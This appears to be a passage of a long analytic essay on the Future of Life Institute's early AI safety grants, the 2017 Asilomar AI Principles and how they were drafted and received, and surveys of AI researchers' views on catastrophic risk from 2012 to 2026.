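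The centre's listed output is modest for 22 per cent of the money, but the list covers only about the first year of a three-year grant. A centre also pays for staff, whose later work is hard to attribute to one funder. There is no known later record of the centre as a separate institution, and FHI itself closed in 2024. Open Philanthropy's review does not discuss the centre by name, so there is no public evaluation of the programme's largest award.

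### Ordinary computer science and the relabelling objection

Stefano Ermon's project is the clearest example of work that stayed ordinary computer science. He proposed to develop ways for self-driving cars and other autonomous systems to reason about probabilities with guarantees of accuracy. FLI lists four papers from this work, all on general problems of inference, sampling and counting.

One of these problems is counting the ways to satisfy a large set of logical conditions. There may be too many to list, so a program adds random extra conditions, each of which rules out about half of the solutions. If roughly one solution is left after ten extra conditions, there were about 2^10, or 1,000, to begin with. Ermon and his colleagues studied how to make the extra conditions simpler without losing the guarantee on the estimate's accuracy. Better counting makes probability estimates more reliable,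 which could help a self-driving car, but researchers had already been working on the counting problem for years for other reasons. FLI gave Ermon another grant in 2018, so it evidently considered the work relevant.

Kaj Sotala received $20,000, the smallest grant, to study whether AI systems could learn moral concepts in the way people do. The Future of Life Institute lists no publication by him. Its list mostly ends in 2016, so it may omit later results, but the project led to no visible line of research comparable to Russell's or Evans's.

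Relabelling is difficult to prove, because researchers normally apply for grants in areas they already know. Russell had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998, and Dietterich's team had long experience of machine learning and planning. The test is whether the grant changed the research question. Russell's group asked how a person should behave towards a robot that is trying to learn their values, which comes directly from the alignment problem. The question in Ermon's papers seems to have stayed much the same. Even Russell's share of FLI's list includes a paper on simplifying the search for good plans, which looks more like capability research than safety research. The 2013 report, on systems that improve themselves, can't have resulted from the grants.

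The objection therefore has some force, but it applies least to the projects that were most clearly about safety. The weakness of those projects is that Russell, Evans and Christiano were already committed to the subject and might have done much the same work without FLI. The newcomers, whom FLI most wanted to attract, were the most likely to continue with their existing research. Liang's project probably came closest to avoiding both problems. He had not been at the Puerto Rico conference, his proposal was about failures that standard machine learning theory largely ignored, and his group published work on those failures within about a year.

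## The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles: drafting, voting and later use

FLI held its second AI conference, Beneficial AI 2017, from January 5 to 8, 2017, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The guests agreed on 23 principles for developing AI, which FLI published the same month and invited the public to sign. The principles mention superintelligence and existential risk. The 2015 letter mentioned neither, which was one reason almost any AI researcher could support it.

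### The grantee workshop and the conference

Recipients of the 2015 grants met first, for a two-day workshop. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) groups their talks by subject, such as value learning, verification and the control of AI systems. The panels were more speculative. One asked whether a self-improving system would take off quickly, slowly or not at all. A "red-team" panel, which included Percy Liang and Eliezer Yudkowsky, looked for ways AGI could go wrong.

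The main conference lasted two and a half days and had much the same four themes as the one in Puerto Rico. Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the five sponsors. Conn lists 157 attendees, one of them unidentified, about twice as many as in 2015. Several important researchers came who had not been in Puerto Rico. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun gave talks, and Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, two of the best-known sceptics, sat on panels. Ng's panel was about automation and work, which he had said worried him more than evil machines. OpenAI, then a year old, sent Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. The American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch also had representatives on panels.

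Scott Alexander attended the conference and described it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He called it partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". One speaker told of a postdoc who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest. Alexander thought FLI had cleverly placed an afternoon on superintelligence between less embarrassing topics, so that guests could tell their friends they had come for the other sessions. In his view, the conference created common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Alexander was sympathetic to AI safety and grateful for the invitation, so this doubt is stronger evidence than his praise. He named few speakers because FLI again discouraged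 guests from reporting who had said what.

The site also recalled the biologists' meeting of 1975, whose history Blue and Hogan trace in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues called for a voluntary moratorium on research with recombinant DNA. The following February, about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, spent four days at Asilomar working out how the research could safely resume. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health included these in its guidelines for funding such research. The biologists were dealing with a specific hazard, and their funder could withhold money. FLI used the same place and name, but no major funder was waiting to adopt its rules.

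### Drafting and voting

FLI described the process in Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). It had five steps:

1. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and simplified the list into a set of draft principles.
3. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and further principles. The organisers then revised the list significantly.
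4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They added several principles, reworded others and in some cases produced competing versions of the same principle.
5. The organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle. The final list contains 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, said in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he had signed the principles because FLI was consolidating earlier sets from Stanford, the White House and the engineering society IEEE. He compared the result to a "meta-analysis".

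The small groups met over lunch, and their mood varied. Alexander thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them. At his table, a Harvard philosophy professor smoothly led the group to what seemed, in hindsight, the obviously right answers. Friends at other tables told him that some people had rolled their eyes at the project and others had become deeply invested in it. His girlfriend reported that some tables "did everything short of come to blows".

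FLI's account omits how many people voted, how much support each principle received and which versions lost. The losing versions would show what the guests could not agree on. Without them, readers cannot tell whether a principle is vague because nobody proposed anything stronger or because a stronger version fell short of 90 per cent.

### The 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three groups of principles:

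| Group | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 5 | The goal of research, funding, links with policymakers, research culture, race avoidance |
| Ethics and values | 13 | Safety, two kinds of transparency, responsibility, value alignment, human values, privacy and liberty, shared benefit and prosperity, human control, non-subversion of society, autonomous weapons |
| Longer-term issues | 5 | Capability caution, importance, risks, recursive self-improvement, the common good |

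Most of the principles in the first two groups would suit an AI researcher with no interest in superintelligence. For example, systems should be safe throughout their working lives, and if one causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. The third group is closer to the concerns of Bostrom and MIRI. According to the last principle, anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity rather than "one state or organization".

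Only three principles, on liberty, risks and recursive self-improvement, use the word "must". Most of the others use "should", and few of them specify who is responsible for carrying them out.

### Race avoidance

According to the race avoidance principle, teams that develop AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Alexander explained the problem behind it with the example of two teams equally close to superintelligence. Whoever finishes first gains an enormous advantage, so both are likely to skip safety testing.

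Good intentions may not be enough, as a simple example shows. Suppose two teams each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both test their systems or if neither does, but a team that skips the tests is certain to beat one that doesn't. Skipping raises a team's chance from 50 to 100 per cent if its rival tests, and from 0 to 50 per cent if its rival skips. Both therefore skip, and each has the same 50 per cent chance as if both had tested, but the winner's system is unsafe.

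Several people FLI interviewed doubted that a principle could solve this. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Susan Craw said that cooperation would be "quite difficult to police" unless people accepted the principle. The philosopher Susan Schneider expected trouble from countries and corporations with "a stake in secrecy". Musk, who had signed the principles, said that companies "kind of have to race" or their competitors would crush them. Lin proposed building a culture of cooperation first, but admitted that this would be hard because anyone who can write code can work on AI, without the shared training, licences and professional codes that doctors and lawyers have.

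Asilomar was also a poor place to start international cooperation. Alexander noted that the guests were mostly Americans and Europeans, and that some had good government connections but they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. He appealed for such contacts on his blog.

### Value alignment

Under the value alignment principle, designers of "highly autonomous" systems should be able to ensure that the systems' goals and behaviour match human values throughout their operation. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, signed the principles but wanted to delete "highly". He argued in *Toby Walsh Interview* (Conn, 2017) that alignment was already a problem for "stupid AI systems". His examples were Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that did not share "our community values" about racism and sexism, and a program that recommended harsher treatment of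 black defendants in American courts. He hoped that solving the problem for simple systems might provide parts of a solution for more capable ones.

A harder question is whose values to use. People disagree about values, and as Lin pointed out, some people's values are bad, so a system that perfectly matched its owner's values could still be dangerous. People who signed FLI's list agreed that AI should have human values, but the list's principle on research funding includes "What set of values should AI be aligned with" among the questions that still need research.

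### Capability caution, importance and risks

The capability caution principle says that people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts have no consensus. Conn asked several researchers about the principle for *How Smart Can AI Get?* (2017), and they all broadly agreed with it, but for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy saw it as a reason for caution and thought that safety researchers should prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do. Guruduth Banavar of IBM saw it as a reason for ambition, because he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be".

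The principle is also one-sided, since it warns against assuming that AI will stop improving but not against assuming that it will soon surpass people. Conn went further than the text by saying that it is safer to assume AI has no upper limits. The guests had voted only to avoid assuming a limit, which is a more modest position.

According to the importance principle, advanced AI could be a "profound change in the history of life on Earth", and people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". Walsh agreed, but thought the same was true of any technology that changes society, including the steam engine and social media. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who worked on AI policy, expected profound change well before AI became "advanced".

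The risks principle also relies on the word "commensurate". It calls for efforts to reduce risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, in proportion to "their expected impact". Conn quotes Lin's objection that very large numbers can make this kind of calculation unreliable. He gave the example of a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 per cent that would affect everyone. With eight billion people, the expected loss is 80 lives. Including 10^16 people who might live in the future raises it to 100 million lives at the same probability. The money and effort the principle requires therefore depend on whether future people are counted, which its text does not specify.

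### Recursive self-improvement

The recursive self-improvement principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

This principle comes closest to a rule in the longer-term group, but it has two gaps. It does not define "strict", and it covers only systems designed for self-improvement. A company might get much the same result by designing a general programming assistant, using it to build a better one, and repeating the process. Because people would still make the decisions at each step, the company could argue that no single system was designed to improve itself.

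### How the 90 per cent rule favoured vague wording

If everyone on FLI's attendance list had voted, 16 people could have blocked any version of a principle. FLI, FHI, MIRI and CSER together had at least that many people at Asilomar. There were very probably also at least 16 AI researchers there who thought superintelligence was a distraction, so a principle had to be acceptable to both groups.

The more detailed a principle is, the harder it is to reach 90 per cent support. Suppose that each specific commitment in a principle loses the votes of a different 4 per cent of voters. A principle with two commitments would get 92 per cent and pass, but adding a third would reduce its support to 88 per cent, and it would fail. Ambiguous wording makes agreement easier. If half the guests wanted strict government inspection of AI laboratories and half wanted strict internal rules, either proposal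 would get 50 per cent, but "strict safety and control measures" could get everyone's vote.

Dan Weld, who had won a 2015 grant, signed the principles because he thought the spirit of the list was right. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he said he had been "a little bit torn" about signing because he disliked the wording of many of the principles. He agreed with the capability caution principle, saying that no scientist should make unjustified assumptions, but he was bothered that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism. He also agreed with the risks principle, but did not think people should spend much time worrying about existential risk from AI.

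Weld's signature therefore counts as support for two of the principles that appear to deal most directly with extreme AI risk, although he did not share the concern behind them. He also complained that the list did not show which principles mattered most. A vote on whether each principle is acceptable cannot show this, because it counts lukewarm agreement the same as strong conviction.

The rule also applied to each principle separately, so the 90 per cent figure does not show that 90 per cent of the guests supported the whole list. If a different tenth of the voters had rejected each of ten principles, every voter would have rejected at least one, although this is unlikely to have happened.

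The high threshold did prevent a small majority from speaking for everyone, and it kept out proposals that only FLI's allies would have supported. At least 90 per cent of participants accepted a sentence containing the words "existential risks", even though the guests included Ng, LeCun and Etzioni. FLI published some of Weld's objections beside the principles, so readers could see that the support was qualified.

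### Signatures

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by January 31, 2017, according to CSER (2017). FLI counted more than 3,800 signatures in its annual report for 2018. By June 2023 there were 5,720, about half as many as for the 2015 letter. More than two years later, the counter on FLI's page still showed the same number, so signing had evidently stopped.

Unlike the 2015 letter, the principles have a published count of the AI researchers who signed. The California Legislature's *CA ACR96* lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, or 31 per cent of the total, and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia". FLI's page calls the Legislature's second group "others", and anyone could join it by filling in a form.

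Signatories included Bengio, Hassabis, Hawking, Musk, Russell and Google's Jeff Dean. According to the Future of Life Institute, leading researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed the principles.

### The California resolutions

The clearest case of outside adoption is a 2018 California resolution supporting the principles. FLI worked on it with Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, and over 60 Assembly members were co-authors. The legislature adopted it on August 30 with no votes against. The resolution supported the principles as "guiding values" and required nobody to do anything, though FLI's annual report called it a "new law".

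Another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a virtually identical resolution in June 2023. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recommended approving it without debate and noted that the principles are not legally binding. No organisation had registered support or opposition. It is unclear whether the resolution passed. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives November 30, 2024 as the date of enactment. But that was the last day of the legislature's two-year session, when unfinished measures expire, so the date may instead be when the resolution expired.

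The committee also wrote that the principles put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits and encourage using AI to benefit the environment, but the principles mention neither profits nor the environment. Legislators evidently found it easier to endorse general principles than to pay for a new state office or impose duties on companies. Two 2023 bills, one to create an office for AI and one to regulate automated decision tools, had already stalled in the legislature's appropriations committees.

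### Influence and similarity

In *Asilomar AI Principles*, a short page about its invitation-only conferences, FLI describes the principles as "broadly recognized as formative" for many later efforts in AI ethics and governance. Blue and Hogan, severe critics of FLI, also credit the principles with helping to set the agenda for later frameworks.

Later sets of principles have much in common with FLI's. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 ethical guidelines for AI and found the most agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues identified eight themes across 36 documents. In an interview that year with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Fjeld remarked on how far companies, governments and advocacy groups had converged. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members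 are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles in 2019 covering topics including safety, transparency and human rights.

This convergence is weak evidence of influence. FLI had compiled its list partly from earlier reports, so later authors could have taken the same ideas from the same places. Privacy and safety are also obvious subjects for any set of AI principles. The spread of the distinctive parts of FLI's list would be better evidence, but they mostly did not spread. The OECD's five principles contain nothing about superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. They include fairness, whereas the Asilomar principles never mention bias or discrimination.

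Even the name "Asilomar Principles" doesn't reliably indicate a link to FLI's 2017 principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles from another meeting at the same conference centre. Its title may refer to the biologists who met there in 1975 as much as to FLI.

Apart from the California resolution, the best-documented later use of the principles was by FLI itself. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. To support the pause, the letter quoted the importance principle, which Walsh had thought would fit any major technology, and argued that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care it required.

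### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint about the principles is that they lack enforcement, but FLI had never promised any. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". Lin thought norms were much better than nothing, but expected "a rough ride" if people relied on them as the main defence. Lin's judgement seems fair. FLI could not have imposed rules on Google or OpenAI in 2017, but the principles also lacked a way for anyone to report on compliance, which would have taken little effort to add.

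Blue and Hogan object more to who wrote the principles. They argue that invited experts, many with a financial interest in AI, set the terms of debate and left the public to react. They quote Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting and later warned that scientists' self-regulation would come too late once corporate researchers dominated a field. They also complain that leading critics of AI's existing harms, such as Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, were missing.

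Some of their details are wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, when it was 157, and they list Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics, although she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another prominent critic of the industry, spoke on a panel. They also describe much of the conference as about circumventing regulation, but the session on law that they quote was about how to update legal systems to keep pace with AI. These errors don't undermine their main objection. The circle was even narrower than they thought, and the public could sign the finished text but had no part in writing it. Weld, who was there, also felt that nearer-term risks had received too little attention.

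Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar, refused to sign the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he argued that the two transparency principles were much too narrow because they apply only when AI causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. For example, an AI companion paid for by advertisers could shift its users' political opinions without causing any harm they noticed. Hibbard wanted developers to disclose what every advanced system is for and how it works.

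One objection to Hibbard's proposal is that disclosure would help malicious developers. He replied that good algorithms give a competitor only about a year's advantage, and that data is the real obstacle. Governments could also look for secret AI projects by checking for heavy use of processors, electricity and network bandwidth. His proposal still conflicts with the aim of keeping self-improving systems under strict control, since publishing how such a system works could help others build one.

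The list offers no way to resolve this or other conflicts between principles. Transparency can compromise privacy, and a benefit to many people can harm a few. Lin noticed that some principles implicitly rely on consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall results, which he thought came naturally to engineers but neglected rights and duties. Walsh would have preferred fewer and more general principles, which might still apply in a hundred years. He compared the list to the US Constitution, which later generations amended. Unlike the Constitution, FLI's list had no courts to interpret it and no procedure for changing it.

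### Race avoidance and self-improvement by 2026

Companies whose researchers had endorsed the principles cooperated to some extent. Several belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry group, but it had started in 2016, before the principles existed. In July 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic set up the Frontier Model Forum to work together on safety.

They also continued to compete. Musk signed the letter calling for a pause in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that by September 2026 AI companies themselves wanted somebody to slow them down. This request supports Craw's and Schneider's doubts, because a company is unlikely to make it if it expects its rivals to cooperate voluntarily. The request may not have been entirely sincere. Axios quotes a New York politician who accused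 technology companies of a long history of saying one thing and paying their lobbyists to do the opposite.

The race avoidance principle clearly did not prevent a race. Whether companies violated it is harder to say, because it forbids cutting corners on safety standards but doesn't forbid racing itself. A company that wrote its own standards could develop AI as fast as it liked and still claim to comply.

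Recursive self-improvement seemed remote to some of the signatories in 2017. Weld said AI systems that build other AI systems might come "maybe someday in the distant future". On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of creating an "automated research intern". It also raised serious unresolved safety questions about AI that can help build more powerful successors. Two days later, it revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. These developments make the capability caution principle, which Weld had found very irritating, look wiser.

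OpenAI could argue that the principle on self-improvement does not yet apply, because an automated intern assists human researchers and is not designed to improve itself. But an assistant that speeds up AI research is a likely route to the rapid improvement the guests at Asilomar had in mind. If the principle applies, building such a system while serious safety questions remain open is hard to reconcile with its requirement for "strict safety and control measures", which it does not specify.

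By 2025, FLI had moved well beyond its own principles. The common good principle allows superintelligence to be developed if it serves widely shared ideals and benefits all humanity. In its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, FLI called for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. The statement has more than 106,000 signatures, over 18 times as many as the Asilomar principles.

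## Surveys of AI researchers and their own accounts of changing their minds

Surveys are the best evidence of opinion across the AI field because they include researchers whom FLI never invited to a conference. But no survey of a representative group is known from just before the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015. The first large survey of machine learning researchers began 16 months after the conference, too late to measure what they had thought before it.

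### Surveys before 2015

AI researchers disagreed about the danger long before FLI existed. In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists (cited in Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

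Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They contacted 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies, a response rate of 31 per cent. They asked respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", which could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Respondents gave an average of 18 per cent to the worst, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

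About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Those from the conferences on artificial general intelligence put the probability of the worst outcome at 24 per cent. The 100 most cited living AI authors were the group closest to the mainstream. Twenty-nine of them replied, and their average was 8 per cent, compared with 6 per cent among 26 members of a Greek AI association. The headline figure therefore overstates how worried technical researchers were, although even they did not dismiss the possibility of catastrophe.

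The survey closest in time to the Puerto Rico conference was *Questionnaire*, an online version of their survey that Müller and Bostrom (2014) opened to the general public in July 2014. Its respondents were volunteers who found the web page, so it cannot substitute for a survey of AI researchers.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In March 2016, AAAI polled 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Fellows are researchers whom the society has honoured for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. Eighty of them (41 per cent) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). Etzioni asked only when "we will achieve Superintelligence", as Bostrom had defined it. None of those who replied expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per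 cent thought it would never happen.

Etzioni concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity, because anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as unworried. They wrote that the same reasoning would lead people to ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

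Dafoe and Russell were right to distinguish forecasts of timing from forecasts of harm, but their evidence was thinner than they implied. They relied on a survey by Bostrom in which more than half of the most-cited authors gave at least a 15 per cent chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure comes from 29 people and includes outcomes that are only "on balance bad".

Etzioni answered that claims about AI's risks should rest on data, and he apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He and Russell had both signed the 2015 letter less than two years before this public dispute over whether most experts saw a threat.

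### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed everyone who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted replied (21 per cent). Katja Grace, the lead author, and her co-author Owain Evans each held one of the 2015 grants. FLI, FHI and Open Philanthropy all supported the work, so the people whose influence is in question helped to pay for the survey. To avoid attracting mainly worried researchers, Grace and colleagues kept the survey short, paid respondents and did not mention its subject in the invitation.

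The median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 20 per cent to an extremely good one. Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise research aimed mainly at minimising AI's potential risks. Forty-eight per cent wanted it given more priority than at present and 12 per cent wanted less. Later papers give the 48 per cent figure as 47 or 49 per cent.

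After reading an excerpt from Russell's argument that a highly capable system may pursue a badly specified objective, 70 per cent of respondents said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63 per cent thought working on this problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. These answers were close to Andrew Ng's position in 2015, and they suggest that FLI had a harder job recruiting researchers than persuading them that the problem was real.

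### The 2019 survey

Baobao Zhang, another co-author of the 2017 paper on that survey, led the next one in autumn 2019. Of 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported that 68 per cent wanted AI safety prioritised more, 20 percentage points higher than in 2016.

They warned that a new definition of safety research might explain some of the increase. The 2016 definition covered work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, and its examples included long-term existential risks. The 2019 definition covered work to make systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions. This later definition is close to FLI's phrase "robust and beneficial", and few engineers would oppose more work of that kind.

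Researchers did not seem more frightened. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. They also combined the answers about all five outcomes into a single score, which had not changed significantly since 2016.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to follow individuals. They contacted all 352 respondents from 2016 again, received 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts. As a group, these 49 had moved their date for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. The comparison covers timing rather than risk and begins after the Puerto Rico conference, but unlike the other surveys, it compares the same people's answers at two dates.

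### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated many of the 2016 questions in two later surveys, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2022 survey received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 per cent. The October 2023 survey, which also recruited researchers from four more publication venues, received 2,778 replies, a rate of 15 per cent. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the project, and the acknowledgements include Tegmark and Tallinn, two of FLI's founders.

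Grace and colleagues returned to the 2016 definition of safety research, and the share of respondents who wanted such research to have more priority was 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. The change of definition in 2019 therefore cannot explain the whole increase since 2016. Chance cannot explain the whole increase either, because the difference between 2016 and 2022 is about twice the usual 95 per cent margin of error for samples of that size.

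Opinion on Russell's argument moved in the same direction. In 2016, 39 per cent of respondents called the problem important or among the most important in the field. In 2023, 54 per cent did, although the later paper labels the "important" answer "very important". Respondents in 2023 still did not generally consider the problem more valuable to work on than other problems.

The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Yet over the same period, which included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

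In 2023, 55 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed said that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

The table puts the comparable answers together.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Want more priority for safety research | Probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all groups | 170 | 31% | Not asked | Mean 18% |
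| Müller and Bostrom, 2013, most-cited authors | 29 | 29% | Not asked | Mean 8% |
| Etzioni's poll, 2016 | 80 | 41% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 48% | Median 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68%, with a different definition | Median 2% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 68% | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | Median 5%, mean 9% |

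### What the changes between surveys mean

The increase in support for safety research does not show how many people changed their minds, because each main survey sampled a different set of authors and the field was growing quickly. Suppose that researchers from 2015 made up a quarter of the 2023 respondents and that 48 per cent of them still wanted safety research to have higher priority. If 77 per cent of the newcomers wanted the same, the total would be 70 per cent even if nobody had changed their mind. The field would still have changed, but the change would have come from people entering AI rather than from those FLI had tried to persuade.

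Respondents also choose whether to take part, which can bias the results. Suppose that half of all AI researchers in 2023 wanted more safety research, and that 21 per cent of them replied but only 9 per cent of the others did. The overall response rate would be 15 per cent, the same as the survey's actual rate, but 70 per cent of the replies would favour more safety research. Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias and found none large enough to affect the results much. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so committed activists did not dominate the sample. A gap as large as 21 to 9 seems unlikely, but a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed.

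Self-selection can be much worse at a public event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at one such event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The Harvard audience was surveyed both before and after the event, which was not done in Puerto Rico.

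The probabilities are unreliable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Respondents who saw examples of other low-probability events gave much lower answers. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but a median of 5 per cent may partly reflect a view that the outcome is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

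The answers about priority may understate the change in one respect. Respondents compared the amount of safety research they wanted with the current amount, which was larger in 2023 than in 2016. Someone who wanted a fixed amount would have been less likely to ask for more in 2023, yet the share asking for more rose.

The surveys provide fairly good evidence that AI researchers came to value safety research more, but little evidence that they came to consider catastrophe more likely. The mean estimate was 8 per cent among the most-cited authors in 2013 and 9 per cent ten years later, although the samples and definitions differ. FLI's letter had sought more support for research, but the measured increase came after 2016, when AI was advancing quickly and its more ordinary harms were becoming familiar. FLI's work may have had a delayed effect, but the surveys cannot separate it from these other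 causes.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

A decade after the first grants, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had had limited exposure to the central concepts of AI safety. The result is disappointing for anyone who hoped that workshops and grants would make these ideas part of every researcher's education.

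By late 2026, opinion seemed to have moved further. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The closest question in 2023 was which rate of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, and 35 per cent chose slower progress while 39 per cent chose faster. The questions are too different to treat this as a rise of 15 or 20 points, but a majority for slowing down would be new and would go well beyond the 2015 letter.

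*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. A panel that keeps the same members can show when individuals change their forecasts, which separate surveys cannot. If such a panel had existed in 2014, it might have shown whether researchers' opinions changed in January 2015.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

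Individual researchers have explained why they changed their minds. Hinton, one of the letter's best-known signatories, was already gloomy about AI in 2015, but for other reasons. According to The New Yorker, he told Bostrom that year that political systems would use it "to terrorize people". He did not expect human-level AI before 2070.

In May 2023 Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away," but that he obviously no longer thought so. In another interview that week, he said that GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person, although it had far fewer connections than a human brain. He took this as a sign that its way of learning might be better than the brain's.

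Bengio had much more contact with FLI. He signed the 2015 letter, spoke at the 2017 Asilomar conference and signed the principles. But he did not speak out strongly until 2023, when he signed FLI's letter calling for a pause and told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In testimony to the US Senate that July, he said that he and many other leading researchers had previously thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that recent progress had convinced them it might take only a few years or a couple of decades.

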